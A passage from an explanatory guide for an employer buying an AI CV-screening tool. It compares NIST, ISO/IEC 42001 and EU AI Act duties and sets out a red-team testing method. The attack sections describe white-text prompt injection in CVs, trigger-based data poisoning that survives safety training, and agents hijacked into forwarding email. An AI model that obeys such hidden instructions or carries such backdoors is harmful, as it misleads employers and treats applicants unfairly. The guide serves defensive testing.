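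One of the objections to NIST's guidance bears directly on overreliance. The guidance calls for "regular tracking" without specifying how often or by what method, so the auditors warn that problems in how people work with AI could go unnoticed. As with MAP 3.5, an employer could report that it had done the tracking after asking its recruiters once a year whether they are happy with the tool.

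## Choosing a framework, and what conformity with it shows

Suppose the CV tool's supplier tells the employer that it follows the NIST AI RMF, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and is preparing for the EU AI Act. Even if all three statements are true, the employer would still know very little about the tool. Nobody checks whether a company follows the AI RMF. An outside auditor checked the supplier's management system before the supplier got the certificate, but may never have run a CV through the tool. The AI Act sets requirements for the tool itself, but they don't apply until December 2027.

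| Document | What it assesses | Who must comply | Who checks | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 and Generative AI Profile | An organisation's work on AI risk | Nobody | Nobody, unless the organisation asks someone | No pass exists |
| Draft SI RMF 2.0 | The same | Nobody | The same | No pass exists |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Nobody, unless a contract demands it | An accredited certification body | The management system met the standard, within the certificate's scope |
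| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | Risk management (23894) and a system's impact on people (42005) | Nobody | Nobody | No pass exists |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A particular AI system, and the conduct of its supplier and users | Suppliers and users within the Act's scope | For CV tools, the supplier before sale and public authorities afterwards | The supplier declares that the tool meets the law |

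### NIST's framework and its draft successor

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF, 2023) lists harm to individuals, groups, communities, society and the environment as well as harm to organisations. According to Dhiman, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024 identifies twelve risk areas that are particular to generative AI or made worse by it, and links its suggested actions to the AI RMF's four functions.

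If a supplier claims to be "aligned with NIST", the employer should ask which subcategories it pursued and what results it got.

NIST's draft AI RMF 2.0 is open for comment until 8 February 2027. It responds to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and draws on more than three years of user feedback. According to gHale, the draft adds material on agents and generative AI, ties the four functions more closely to the stages of an AI system's life, and clarifies an organisation's roles in managing risk. It also puts more emphasis on risk management as a way to get the benefits of AI.

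The draft is compatible with version 1.0, so the employer has no reason to wait for the final version. It should read the final wording closely, however, because the Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a subcategory can keep its number while its text changes. An employer that cites the AI RMF in its fair hiring policy should therefore record which version it means.

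### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a repeating cycle in which an organisation plans how to manage its AI, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation must assess its AI risks, and also the impact of any system that could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on assessing risks and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing impacts, but an organisation cannot be certified against either.

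To certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, an accredited body audits it, issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, and returns every year for a shorter audit. The auditor checks that the organisation has procedures, follows them and keeps records. Suppose the supplier's procedure is to test each release and have a manager approve the result. The records show that the latest release was wrong about 20% of applicants with foreign degrees, and that a manager saw this figure and approved the release. An auditor could well pass the supplier even though the tool is bad, because the supplier followed its procedure and a responsible person made a documented decision.

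It does have some value. A supplier without any such process might never have measured the 20%, and the employer could not have asked to see it. But the employer needs to ask, because the figure won't be on the certificate.

The employer should also ask for the certificate's scope statement, since a large supplier may have certified its customer-service chatbot and left out the CV tool. It should also request the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier has adopted and gives its reasons for omitting any others. Even a certificate with a wide scope covers only the supplier's management, so it can't show whether the employer's own recruiters check the tool's recommendations.

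### Two meanings of risk

An organisation can manage risk well by one definition and badly by another. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard that ISO/IEC 23894 adapts to AI, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which in practice means the objectives of the organisation managing the risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Act's aims include protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

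Suppose the employer has 300 vacancies, and the tool wrongly recommends rejecting 200 well-qualified applicants with foreign degrees. The recruiters follow its recommendations. The employer's objectives are to fill its posts on time, at low cost and with competent people, and with 12,000 applicants it manages this easily. A manager puts the chance of a discrimination claim at 2% a year and the cost at €200,000, which gives an expected loss of €4,000. The tool saves about 1,000 hours of reading, worth €40,000. The manager rates the risk as low and accepts it. If risk means an effect on the employer's objectives, this is a reasonable decision.

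The 200 applicants have each lost a fair chance of a job because of where they studied. The employer loses little from the error because it has many other candidates, but that doesn't help the applicants. By the Act's definition the harm is both probable and serious, and the €40,000 has no bearing on either. The definitions can also diverge in the other direction. If the tool breaks down for a week in the busiest season, the employer's objectives suffer, but hardly anyone's rights are affected.

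ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap by requiring the impact assessment, so a certified organisation can't simply leave applicants out. But the organisation still decides how much harm to them it will accept. To guard against the manager's mistake, the employer can give its risk register separate columns for harm to itself and harm to applicants, each with its own limit, so that a saving in one can't offset a harm in the other.

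The committee that writes Europe's AI standards thought the difference warranted a separate text. In 2024 it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024). The resulting draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (StandICT.eu, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*). *AI Risk Management*, a summary by Germany's standards body, DIN, adds that the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft requires suppliers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. This approach would get a yes on the fourth question of the coverage test if suppliers had to apply it to the particular risk in question.

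### The AI Act's dates and missing standards

The European Commission's *AI Act* classes CV-sorting software as high-risk. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality and governance, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states these in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to define how to meet them in practice.

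The requirements were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The requirements were delayed partly because the standards were late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. The two bodies missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

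Only one of the standards can currently give a supplier a presumption of conformity. The others that matter most to the employer are still drafts, which the prefix "prEN" indicates:

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The supplier's quality management | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft available since June |
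| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft submitted for comment in May |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |

Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists the drafts, and iTeh's standards catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives the date for the cybersecurity draft. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, but suppliers gained the presumption of conformity only three months later, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal.

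EN 18286 changes less for the employer than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says, "This standard changes everything." The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission states in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption of conformity is limited to what a standard covers. A supplier that follows EN 18286 perfectly is therefore presumed to conform on quality management, but not on its tool's accuracy or security. A presumption also isn't proof, and a regulator with contrary evidence can still find that the supplier broke the law.

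An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace EN 18286. In a webinar on the new standard, the British standards body BSI (2026) warned that existing standards don't match the duties in Article 17 as written. For instance, Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including its conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide one. Suppliers of a tool's underlying language model may instead cite the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it gives no presumption of conformity either.

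The Act also requires fewer outside checks than many buyers probably expect. Before selling a recruitment tool, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself, declares that the tool complies and adds the CE marking. Among the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Voluntary certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore involves an independent auditor, even though the Act, which is binding, lets the same supplier assess its own recruitment tool. Public authorities can investigate later, but the CE marking on such a tool is based on the supplier's own assessment.

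The content of the unfinished standards therefore matters, because they will shape what suppliers check when they assess themselves. The public has had a limited view of how the standards are being drafted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies drafting them work more openly.

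Some tools may stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. The rules apply to a system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type and model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. But a private employer that buys the CV tool today could still be using it in 2031 without the supplier having assessed it under the Act. Replacing the language model inside the tool looks like a significant design change, but a supplier would have an interest in arguing otherwise, and the amending law doesn't settle the question.

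### Whether conformity reduces harm

There is no good evidence yet that adopting any of these frameworks, or getting a certificate, reduces harm from AI. It is still early, because ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so even the oldest certificates are only now nearing the end of their three-year term, and the Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. Critics whom Dhiman cites also worry that the Act relies more on procedure than on continuing assessment of actual effects.

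A simple comparison of certified and uncertified suppliers wouldn't show whether certification reduces failures, because careful companies are more likely to seek it. They might have fewer failures even if certification changed nothing about how they work. But if careful companies tend to get certified, a certificate is still a useful sign of care for an employer choosing a supplier, whether or not certification makes companies more careful. The sign will become less reliable as more customers insist on certification, since careless suppliers will then get certified too.

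Some organisations adopt a framework mainly for legal protection, which can disappear. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A 2023 federal executive order had also promoted the AI RMF, but the White House rescinded it in January 2025. The framework outlasted both changes, as would any test results a company had gathered by following it. An employer could use records of how often its tool was wrong, and what it did about it, as evidence under almost any law, while a policy document that merely cites the AI RMF helps only as long as the law rewards adopting the framework.

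### What the employer should choose

The employer doesn't have to pick a single document. If it is in the EU, or uses the tool's output there, the Act applies whatever else it adopts. For everyday work, it could use the AI RMF with the Generative AI Profile, which are free and divide the job into manageable parts. It could also borrow the method of ISO/IEC 42005 to assess the effects on applicants. Getting its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for one purchased tool would probably be poor value, because the same money would buy more protection if spent on testing. A supplier with many customers has a better case for certification, since it can use one audit to answer the same questions from all of them.

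### Which duties fall on whom

Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer. Here the supplier is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Most of the duties for high-risk tools fall on the supplier. The supplier must manage the tool's risks, govern the data used to build it, write the technical documentation and instructions, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. It must also run a quality management system, carry out the conformity assessment, register the tool in an EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

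Article 26 contains most of the employer's duties, which concern its own use of the tool. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

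Article 4, as amended in July 2026, already requires suppliers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff. The amendment softened the original duty and made explicit that they don't have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. An employer could probably comply by running a sensible training course, even if the recruiters who took it went on accepting every AI recommendation. Discrimination and data-protection law also apply now, regardless of the Act's timetable.

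A private employer usually won't have to carry out the fundamental-rights impact assessment that the Act also requires, which applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. Data-protection law will probably require the employer to assess its use of applicants' personal data, and it would be wise for the employer to extend that assessment to wrongful rejections. The supplier can assess the tool in general, but it doesn't know which jobs the employer advertises or how hurried the employer's recruiters are.

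The employer can also become a provider by accident if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk. Suppose a recruiter sets up the company's general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The chatbot's developer may never have intended it for recruitment, and the employer could then owe all the duties of a provider, including technical documentation for a model whose internals it has never seen. Adjusting the purchased CV tool with the employer's own hiring records might have the same effect, if the original provider didn't plan for that change in its conformity assessment.

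In such cases the original supplier must normally cooperate and provide information, and the amending law introduced fines for failing to do so. But the law firm Steptoe notes that this duty does not apply if the original provider expressly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer considering the chatbot should first check its terms of use for such a restriction.

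### What to demand in the contract

The employer can't transfer its own legal duties to the supplier. A promise to pay the employer's losses would help with a claim, but it wouldn't get a wrongly rejected applicant an interview. The contract is more useful for obtaining information and access that the law either doesn't guarantee or won't guarantee until 2027. It should provide that:

1. The supplier accepts the role of provider, treats the tool as high-risk, and names screening for the employer's kinds of jobs as an intended purpose.
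2. The supplier makes the tool comply with the high-risk rules by 2 December 2027, even if the exemption for older systems would excuse it.
3. The supplier hands over its test results for attacks and for errors by group, including the number of cases and how it chose them.
4. The employer may run its own tests, including simulated attacks. Standard software terms often forbid these.
5. The supplier gives notice before it changes the language model or anything else that could alter recommendations, and allows time to test the new version. If the new version fails, the employer may keep the old one or leave.
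6. The employer gets a log of every recommendation, with the version of the tool that produced it. Six months of logs may be too few, because a rejected applicant may bring a claim later.
7. The supplier's agreement with the developer of the language model permits use in recruitment and gives the supplier the information it needs for its own duties.
8. The supplier reports serious faults promptly, lets the employer suspend the tool without penalty, and deletes or returns all CVs when the contract ends.

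The first item counters the common argument that a tool is exempt because a recruiter makes the final decision. The Act exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, but a supplier that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the tool, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A tool that evaluates applicants from their work history almost certainly profiles them.

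A large supplier may refuse to negotiate with an employer that has only 20 recruiters. The employer should then insist on the right to test the tool and on notice of changes, because these would let it discover much of what the supplier won't disclose. If it can't get them, it should look for another tool.

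## Adversarial attacks: checking coverage and filling the gap

White text on a CV is only one way to attack the employer's tool, and a framework may cover some attacks but not others. Hamin and colleagues sort known attacks into classes in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, and five of these classes matter most to the employer.

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. For example, image-recognition models have classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

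Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. A poisoned model can behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so a test on ordinary CVs wouldn't expose the fault. The fault can also survive later safety training.

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. The attacker may reconstruct whole records, or only work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. If the employer had fine-tuned the tool on old applications, even the second kind of attack could reveal who had applied, which could harm an applicant whose current boss found out.

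Prompt injection is direct when the person using the model types the instructions, and indirect when the instructions come in material from someone else. The white text is indirect because the recruiter running the tool doesn't know it is there.

Agents are vulnerable to all of these attacks. An agent repeatedly prompts a model, uses the answer to choose a tool such as email or a web browser, and puts the tool's result into the next prompt. An instruction that enters at one step can therefore steer every later step. Researchers have shown, for instance, how an attacker could make a model inside an email program forward messages to the attacker's inbox.

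### Scoring Article 15, ISO/IEC 42001 and the SI RMF 2.0 draft

The coverage test gives these results for adversarial attacks:

| Question | AI Act, Article 15 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SI RMF 2.0 draft (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named and defined | Yes | No | Yes |
| Specific action | No | No | Yes |
| Way of measuring | No | No | Yes |
| Acceptance level, or duty to set one | Yes | No | No |
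| Repeated in use and after changes | Yes, narrowly | Yes | No |
| Independent check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Force | Binding from December 2027 | Binding on certificate holders | Advisory or optional |

Article 15 lists data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a CV is an input designed to make the model err. Suppliers must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate", but the Act doesn't specify which measures. One supplier could hire people to attack its tool, while another could install a filter without ever testing it against attacks. The Act also doesn't specify a metric for resistance to attack.

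The Act does better on acceptance levels. Article 9 requires suppliers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance, and the tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. The Act also meets the repetition criterion, but only narrowly. Suppliers must monitor compliance after the sale and redo the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a supplier might decide that a routine model update isn't substantial. For recruitment tools, the supplier assesses itself, so there is no independent check. The European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, may eventually supply the missing action and measure, but it is still a draft.

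ISO/IEC 42001 does worse because it covers AI risk management in general. Its guidance mentions a few attacks, such as data poisoning, without defining them, and Huwyler notes that it has no mature set of controls matched to specific threats. A certified organisation must set criteria for acceptable risk, but these can be as general as the risk tolerances in NIST's framework and need not include a limit on successful attacks. The standard's two yes answers come from general rules that require impartial internal audits and a new risk assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes.

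The scores for the SI RMF 2.0 draft are carried over from MEASURE 2.7 in version 1.0. They are a reasonable starting point because gHale reports that the draft leaves the framework's overall structure unchanged, but NIST could fix both failures by adding a sentence. Anyone who scores the final text should check whether it requires setting a limit on successful attacks and repeating the attacks after a change. The new material on agents may also affect the result.

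NIST's framework and the AI Act fail on different questions, and together they cover all six. The employer can therefore take the red-team exercise and its independent assessor from NIST, and the threshold set in advance and the repeated testing from the Act. It doesn't have to wait until December 2027.

### What the specialist documents add

Neither of those documents describes attacks in enough detail for a tester to reproduce them. Several specialist documents come closer.

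NIST's taxonomy gives each class of attack an identifier, describes the defences and their limits, and lists public benchmarks and testing tools. One of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, measures how easily prompt injection can hijack an agent through the data its tools return. In the taxonomy, Hamin and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because they think the answer depends too much on how a system is used. NIST says the November 2026 draft has a separate index of attacks on agents. It is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

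The Cyber AI Profile, NIST's draft adaptation of its Cybersecurity Framework, focuses on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The employer mainly needs the first. Inside Privacy lists suggestions such as giving each AI system its own identity and credentials, restricting agents from running arbitrary code, and writing AI-specific risks into the organisation's formal statement of risk tolerance. The profile also ranks outcomes by priority but doesn't give instructions for achieving them. In *Cyber AI Profiles*, Farmer and Abutouq describe the December 2025 text as a preliminary draft, with an initial public draft to follow once NIST had reviewed the comments.

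MITRE ATLAS is an online catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI, modelled on MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important weaknesses in applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition. Huwyler finds ATLAS useful to red teams but notes that it largely ignores failures that don't involve an attacker, and that the OWASP list covers only language models. Neither limitation matters much for testing attacks on this tool, which runs on a language model.

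The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has written requirements that a buyer can put to a supplier. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, sets a security baseline for AI models and systems. The risks it addresses include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. An earlier ETSI specification with the same subtitle had 13 principles and 72 trackable requirements, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025). The employer could ask its supplier to show what it has done about each of the current requirements.

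ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October (ISO/IEC, 2026), is the newest finished standard among these documents. It offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. The security consultancy IsecT (2026) counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, each with about a page on what the attack is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. IsecT criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insider threats, and observes that it covers attacks that worry a system's owner, not those that worry users or third parties. The applicant who loses an interview to someone with a manipulated CV is a third party, so the employer must itself add the harm to that applicant.

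| Document | Best use for the employer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 edition | Choosing which attacks to consider | Final |
| NIST taxonomy, 2026 edition | The same, for a tool that acts as an agent | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Adding AI to an existing security programme | Preliminary draft issued December 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Planning realistic attacks | In use, and MITRE updates it online |
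| OWASP lists | A short checklist for developers and testers | 2025 edition for language models, and a separate list for agents since December 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements to put to a supplier | Published, but gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | A page of advice on each threat | Published, guidance only |

An employer with 20 recruiters could plan a first test using only two of the seven, the OWASP list and the 2025 taxonomy, which are both free.

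### Vassilev's argument that guardrails always fail

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and the taxonomy's first author, offers a mathematical proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that any finite set of guardrails lets some unacceptable prompt through. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a system from acting on such prompts. NIST announced the result in June as support for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating.

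The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a consistent, finite set of rules for mathematics always leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which is about the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints a million random digits usually has to contain nearly all the information in those digits.

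Vassilev imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. He applies it to statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. The argument then goes like this:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words.
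2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
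4. That search program is short, because n is the only part of it that grows. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 50,000.
5. A program of about 50,020 bits would then output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

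This shows that the checker can't prove something about the length of programs, but a filter doesn't need to. It only has to recognise that a prompt is forbidden, and a prompt can be easy to recognise even if nobody can prove how long the shortest program that outputs it is. For example, a filter that blocks everything can't verify Vassilev's statement for large n, yet no attack gets past it. Such a filter would be useless, but it shows that the claim about guardrails doesn't follow from the theorem.

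Another problem with that step is that the proof defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", and the search program has to be able to go through them. The argument is therefore about prompts that the guardrails already catch, and doesn't produce one that they miss.

Vassilev also gives a version of his argument for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle, but nobody could compile it. With an alphabet of just 30 symbols, a page of 3,000 characters allows more than 10^4,400 different texts. Vassilev similarly writes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt within the limit. This is a good argument for expecting gaps, and it doesn't depend on Gödel.

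His practical conclusion is probably right anyway, at least for systems that have to accept free text. Hamin and colleagues cite a different theoretical result, that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger the behaviour. If so, training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to attack. Experimental evidence also supports his conclusion. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a study in which some evasion methods got past widely deployed guardrails up to 100% of the time.

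### Whether an attack exists and what it costs to find

Even if everyone accepted that some text will always fool the CV tool, the employer would still not know whether an applicant could find that text in an afternoon or only with a government's resources. How hard it is to find is most of what matters to the employer. Vassilev agrees that his proof does not show attackers how to find such text. According to NIST, he wants defenders to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

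An applicant can't easily find a trick that works by testing it on real vacancies. She can usually submit only one CV per vacancy, and weeks later she gets an interview or a rejection with no explanation. If a trick works 2% of the time, she would need 50 applications on average to succeed once. But she may be able to practise at home on the same underlying language model, as many times as she likes. If she finds something that works and posts it online, other applicants can use it without repeating the work.

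The tool can therefore suddenly become much easier to attack, even if neither the employer nor the supplier has changed anything. An update from the supplier can have the same effect, so one round of testing can't be enough, however well the tool does. Testing is still worthwhile because, as Hamin and colleagues point out, it can close off many routes and make the rest too difficult for most attackers to attempt. They add that organisations may also need protection that doesn't depend on testing.

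The employer should list the entry points, model the attacker, test, fix what fails, limit the damage a successful attack can do, and retest after each change.

### Entry points and attackers

An entry point is any place where text or data from outside can reach the model. People tend to list the upload button and stop there. For the employer, a fuller list might look like this:

| Entry point | Who could use it | What a success would look like |
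|---|---|---|
| CVs, cover letters and form answers | Any applicant | An unjustified "advance" |
| Web pages, if the tool follows links in CVs | Whoever controls the page | The same, from a CV that looks clean |
| Past hiring records used to adjust the tool | Someone with access to the records | Lasting favour for CVs with a chosen feature |
| The recruiters' chat window, if there is one | A recruiter, or someone with a stolen password | Other applicants' personal details |
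| The supplier's model and its updates | Someone at the supplier, or an intruder there | A hidden fault in every customer's tool |
| Email and calendar, if the tool can use them | Anyone whose text the tool reads | Messages or invitations that nobody approved |

For each entry point, the employer should then record the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system, which are the headings NIST's taxonomy uses. An ordinary applicant wants an interview, can change only their own documents, and knows at most the tool's name. Someone who wants to steal 12,000 people's personal data will have more patience and skill. The employer can reasonably test the attacks an applicant might try and ask the supplier for evidence about poisoning of the underlying model, which no customer can test for properly.

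### Testing and what the numbers mean

The testers should work on a separate copy of the system, so that no manipulated CV gets into a real competition. They also need to define a successful attack before they start. For this tool, an attack succeeds if it changes the recommendation from "reject" to "advance" while the applicant's actual qualifications stay the same.

Suppose the employer's testers take 200 old CVs that the tool recommends rejecting and manipulate each one. The recommendation changes for 14 of them, so the attack success rate is 14 divided by 200, or 7%.

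Another 200 CVs would give a somewhat different figure, so the testers should report a range. A standard formula for this is the Wilson interval, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.07 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 4% to 11%. If 120 of the year's 12,000 applicants tried this manipulation, the employer should expect between 5 and 14 unjustified recommendations. If 1,200 tried it, the employer should expect ten times as many, even though the success rate had not changed.

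If none of the 200 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1.5%, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.985 to the power of 200, or just under 5%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

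This limit holds only for the attack methods that the testers tried. The calculation also treats the 200 CVs as a random sample of the attacks the employer will face, but real attackers don't choose at random. Suppose the testers used ten methods on 20 CVs each, and all 14 successes came from one method. That method works 70% of the time, with an interval of about 48% to 85%, and it is the one applicants will share. The overall figure of 7% would be badly misleading, so testers should report the worst method separately. Even if a method fails on all 20 CVs, that only shows that its success rate is below about 14%.

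Srivastava and colleagues add two cautions. First, testers should repeat their runs, because language models can answer the same prompt differently, which makes success rates vary between sessions. The employer should also run the 200 unmanipulated CVs a second time. If three recommendations change without manipulation, a few of the 14 are probably noise. Second, the attack attempts must fit the application. A bank learns little about its customer-service chatbot from a general collection of forbidden questions, and the employer would learn even less about a tool that reads CVs.

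The employer has to set its acceptance level before it sees the results. It might decide, for example, that the upper end of the range must be below 2% for every method. That rules out the tool with 14 successes. It also requires at least 150 attempts per method, because with fewer, the upper end would be too high even if every attempt failed. An employer that can't run that many attempts can choose a higher limit, but it should record that choice and the reason for it.

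### Fixing, limiting the damage and retesting

To guard against hidden text, the supplier could have the tool read only what a person would see on the page. Other defences mark the CV as untrusted material, filter instructions out of it, or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document. Hamin and colleagues warn that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack their designers hadn't foreseen. The testers should therefore withhold a few attack methods from the supplier and use them to check the finished fix, since it may otherwise work only against attacks the supplier already knew about.

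Filters also flag honest applicants. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 120 manipulated CVs and wrongly flags 2% of the other 11,880. It then flags 108 cheats and 238 honest applicants, so more than two thirds of the people flagged are honest. Many of them may have used an odd template. A flagged CV should therefore go to a person and never be rejected automatically.

Since some attacks will succeed regardless, the employer should arrange the system so that a success achieves little. Hamin and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. They mention using several models with different permissions, or letting the model deal with such material only through a tightly defined interface. For the CV tool, this could mean:

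- The tool processes each CV in a separate session, without access to any other applicant's data.
- It can return only "advance" or "reject" and a short list of the qualifications it found, each with the line of the CV that supports it.
- It can't send email, open links or change records. If the employer later gives it such powers, a recruiter approves each action.
- The log keeps the original file, so that investigators can find every other CV with the same manipulation.
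- A named person can suspend the tool, and recruiters know how to work without it.

These limits prevent a manipulated CV from exposing thousands of people's personal details, which it might otherwise do. The worst remaining outcome is that its author gets an interview she doesn't deserve. A recruiter can still prevent that, although a later section shows why the employer shouldn't rely on the recruiter to do so.

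The employer will have to write its own plan for responding to an attack, because NIST has not yet updated its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST lists that update among the work still to do after its May 2026 workshop.

The employer should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, someone edits the tool's instructions, or the tool gains a new file format or connection. It should also retest on a schedule, perhaps every three months, because new attacks appear even when the tool stays the same. Each round should include the old attacks, in case an update has undone a fix, and some published since the last round.

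Small differences between rounds are weak evidence of a real change. If the testers use 200 fresh CVs in each round and successful attacks fall from 14 to 8, chance could easily explain the drop. Using the same CVs in both rounds makes the comparison more precise, as long as the supplier hasn't seen them.

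## Bias: checking coverage and filling the gap

The CV tool can treat applicants unfairly even if nobody attacks it. Bias can come from the data it was trained on, the labels that marked which answers were right, the language model inside it, or the way the employer uses it.

A model can become biased when its training data includes too few people from some group. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool had learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

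Faulty labels are harder to notice. A label is the answer attached to each training example, such as "hired" or "rejected". Suppose the employer's managers used to reject good applicants aged over 50. A tool that reproduced their decisions perfectly would score 100% for accuracy but be just as biased as they were, and training it on more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

The language model has already learned associations between names, places, schools and jobs, even if nobody has fine-tuned it on hiring records. It can infer an applicant's sex from a netball team and ethnicity from a surname. NIST warns that AI systems can increase the speed and scale of bias. At the hypothetical employer, one prejudiced recruiter affects 600 applicants a year, while a biased tool affects all 12,000. If other employers buy tools built on the same model, they may all turn down the same people. NIST's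 Generative AI Profile puts bias and sameness in one risk category, which FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1* lists as "Harmful Bias and Homogenization".

Finally, the employer can add bias that the supplier cannot find. If a manager writes "recent graduate" in a job description for no good reason, the tool will apply that requirement and reject older applicants. A later section covers whether recruiters would correct such a recommendation.

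### Scoring MEASURE 2.11 and Article 10

The coverage test gives these results for bias:

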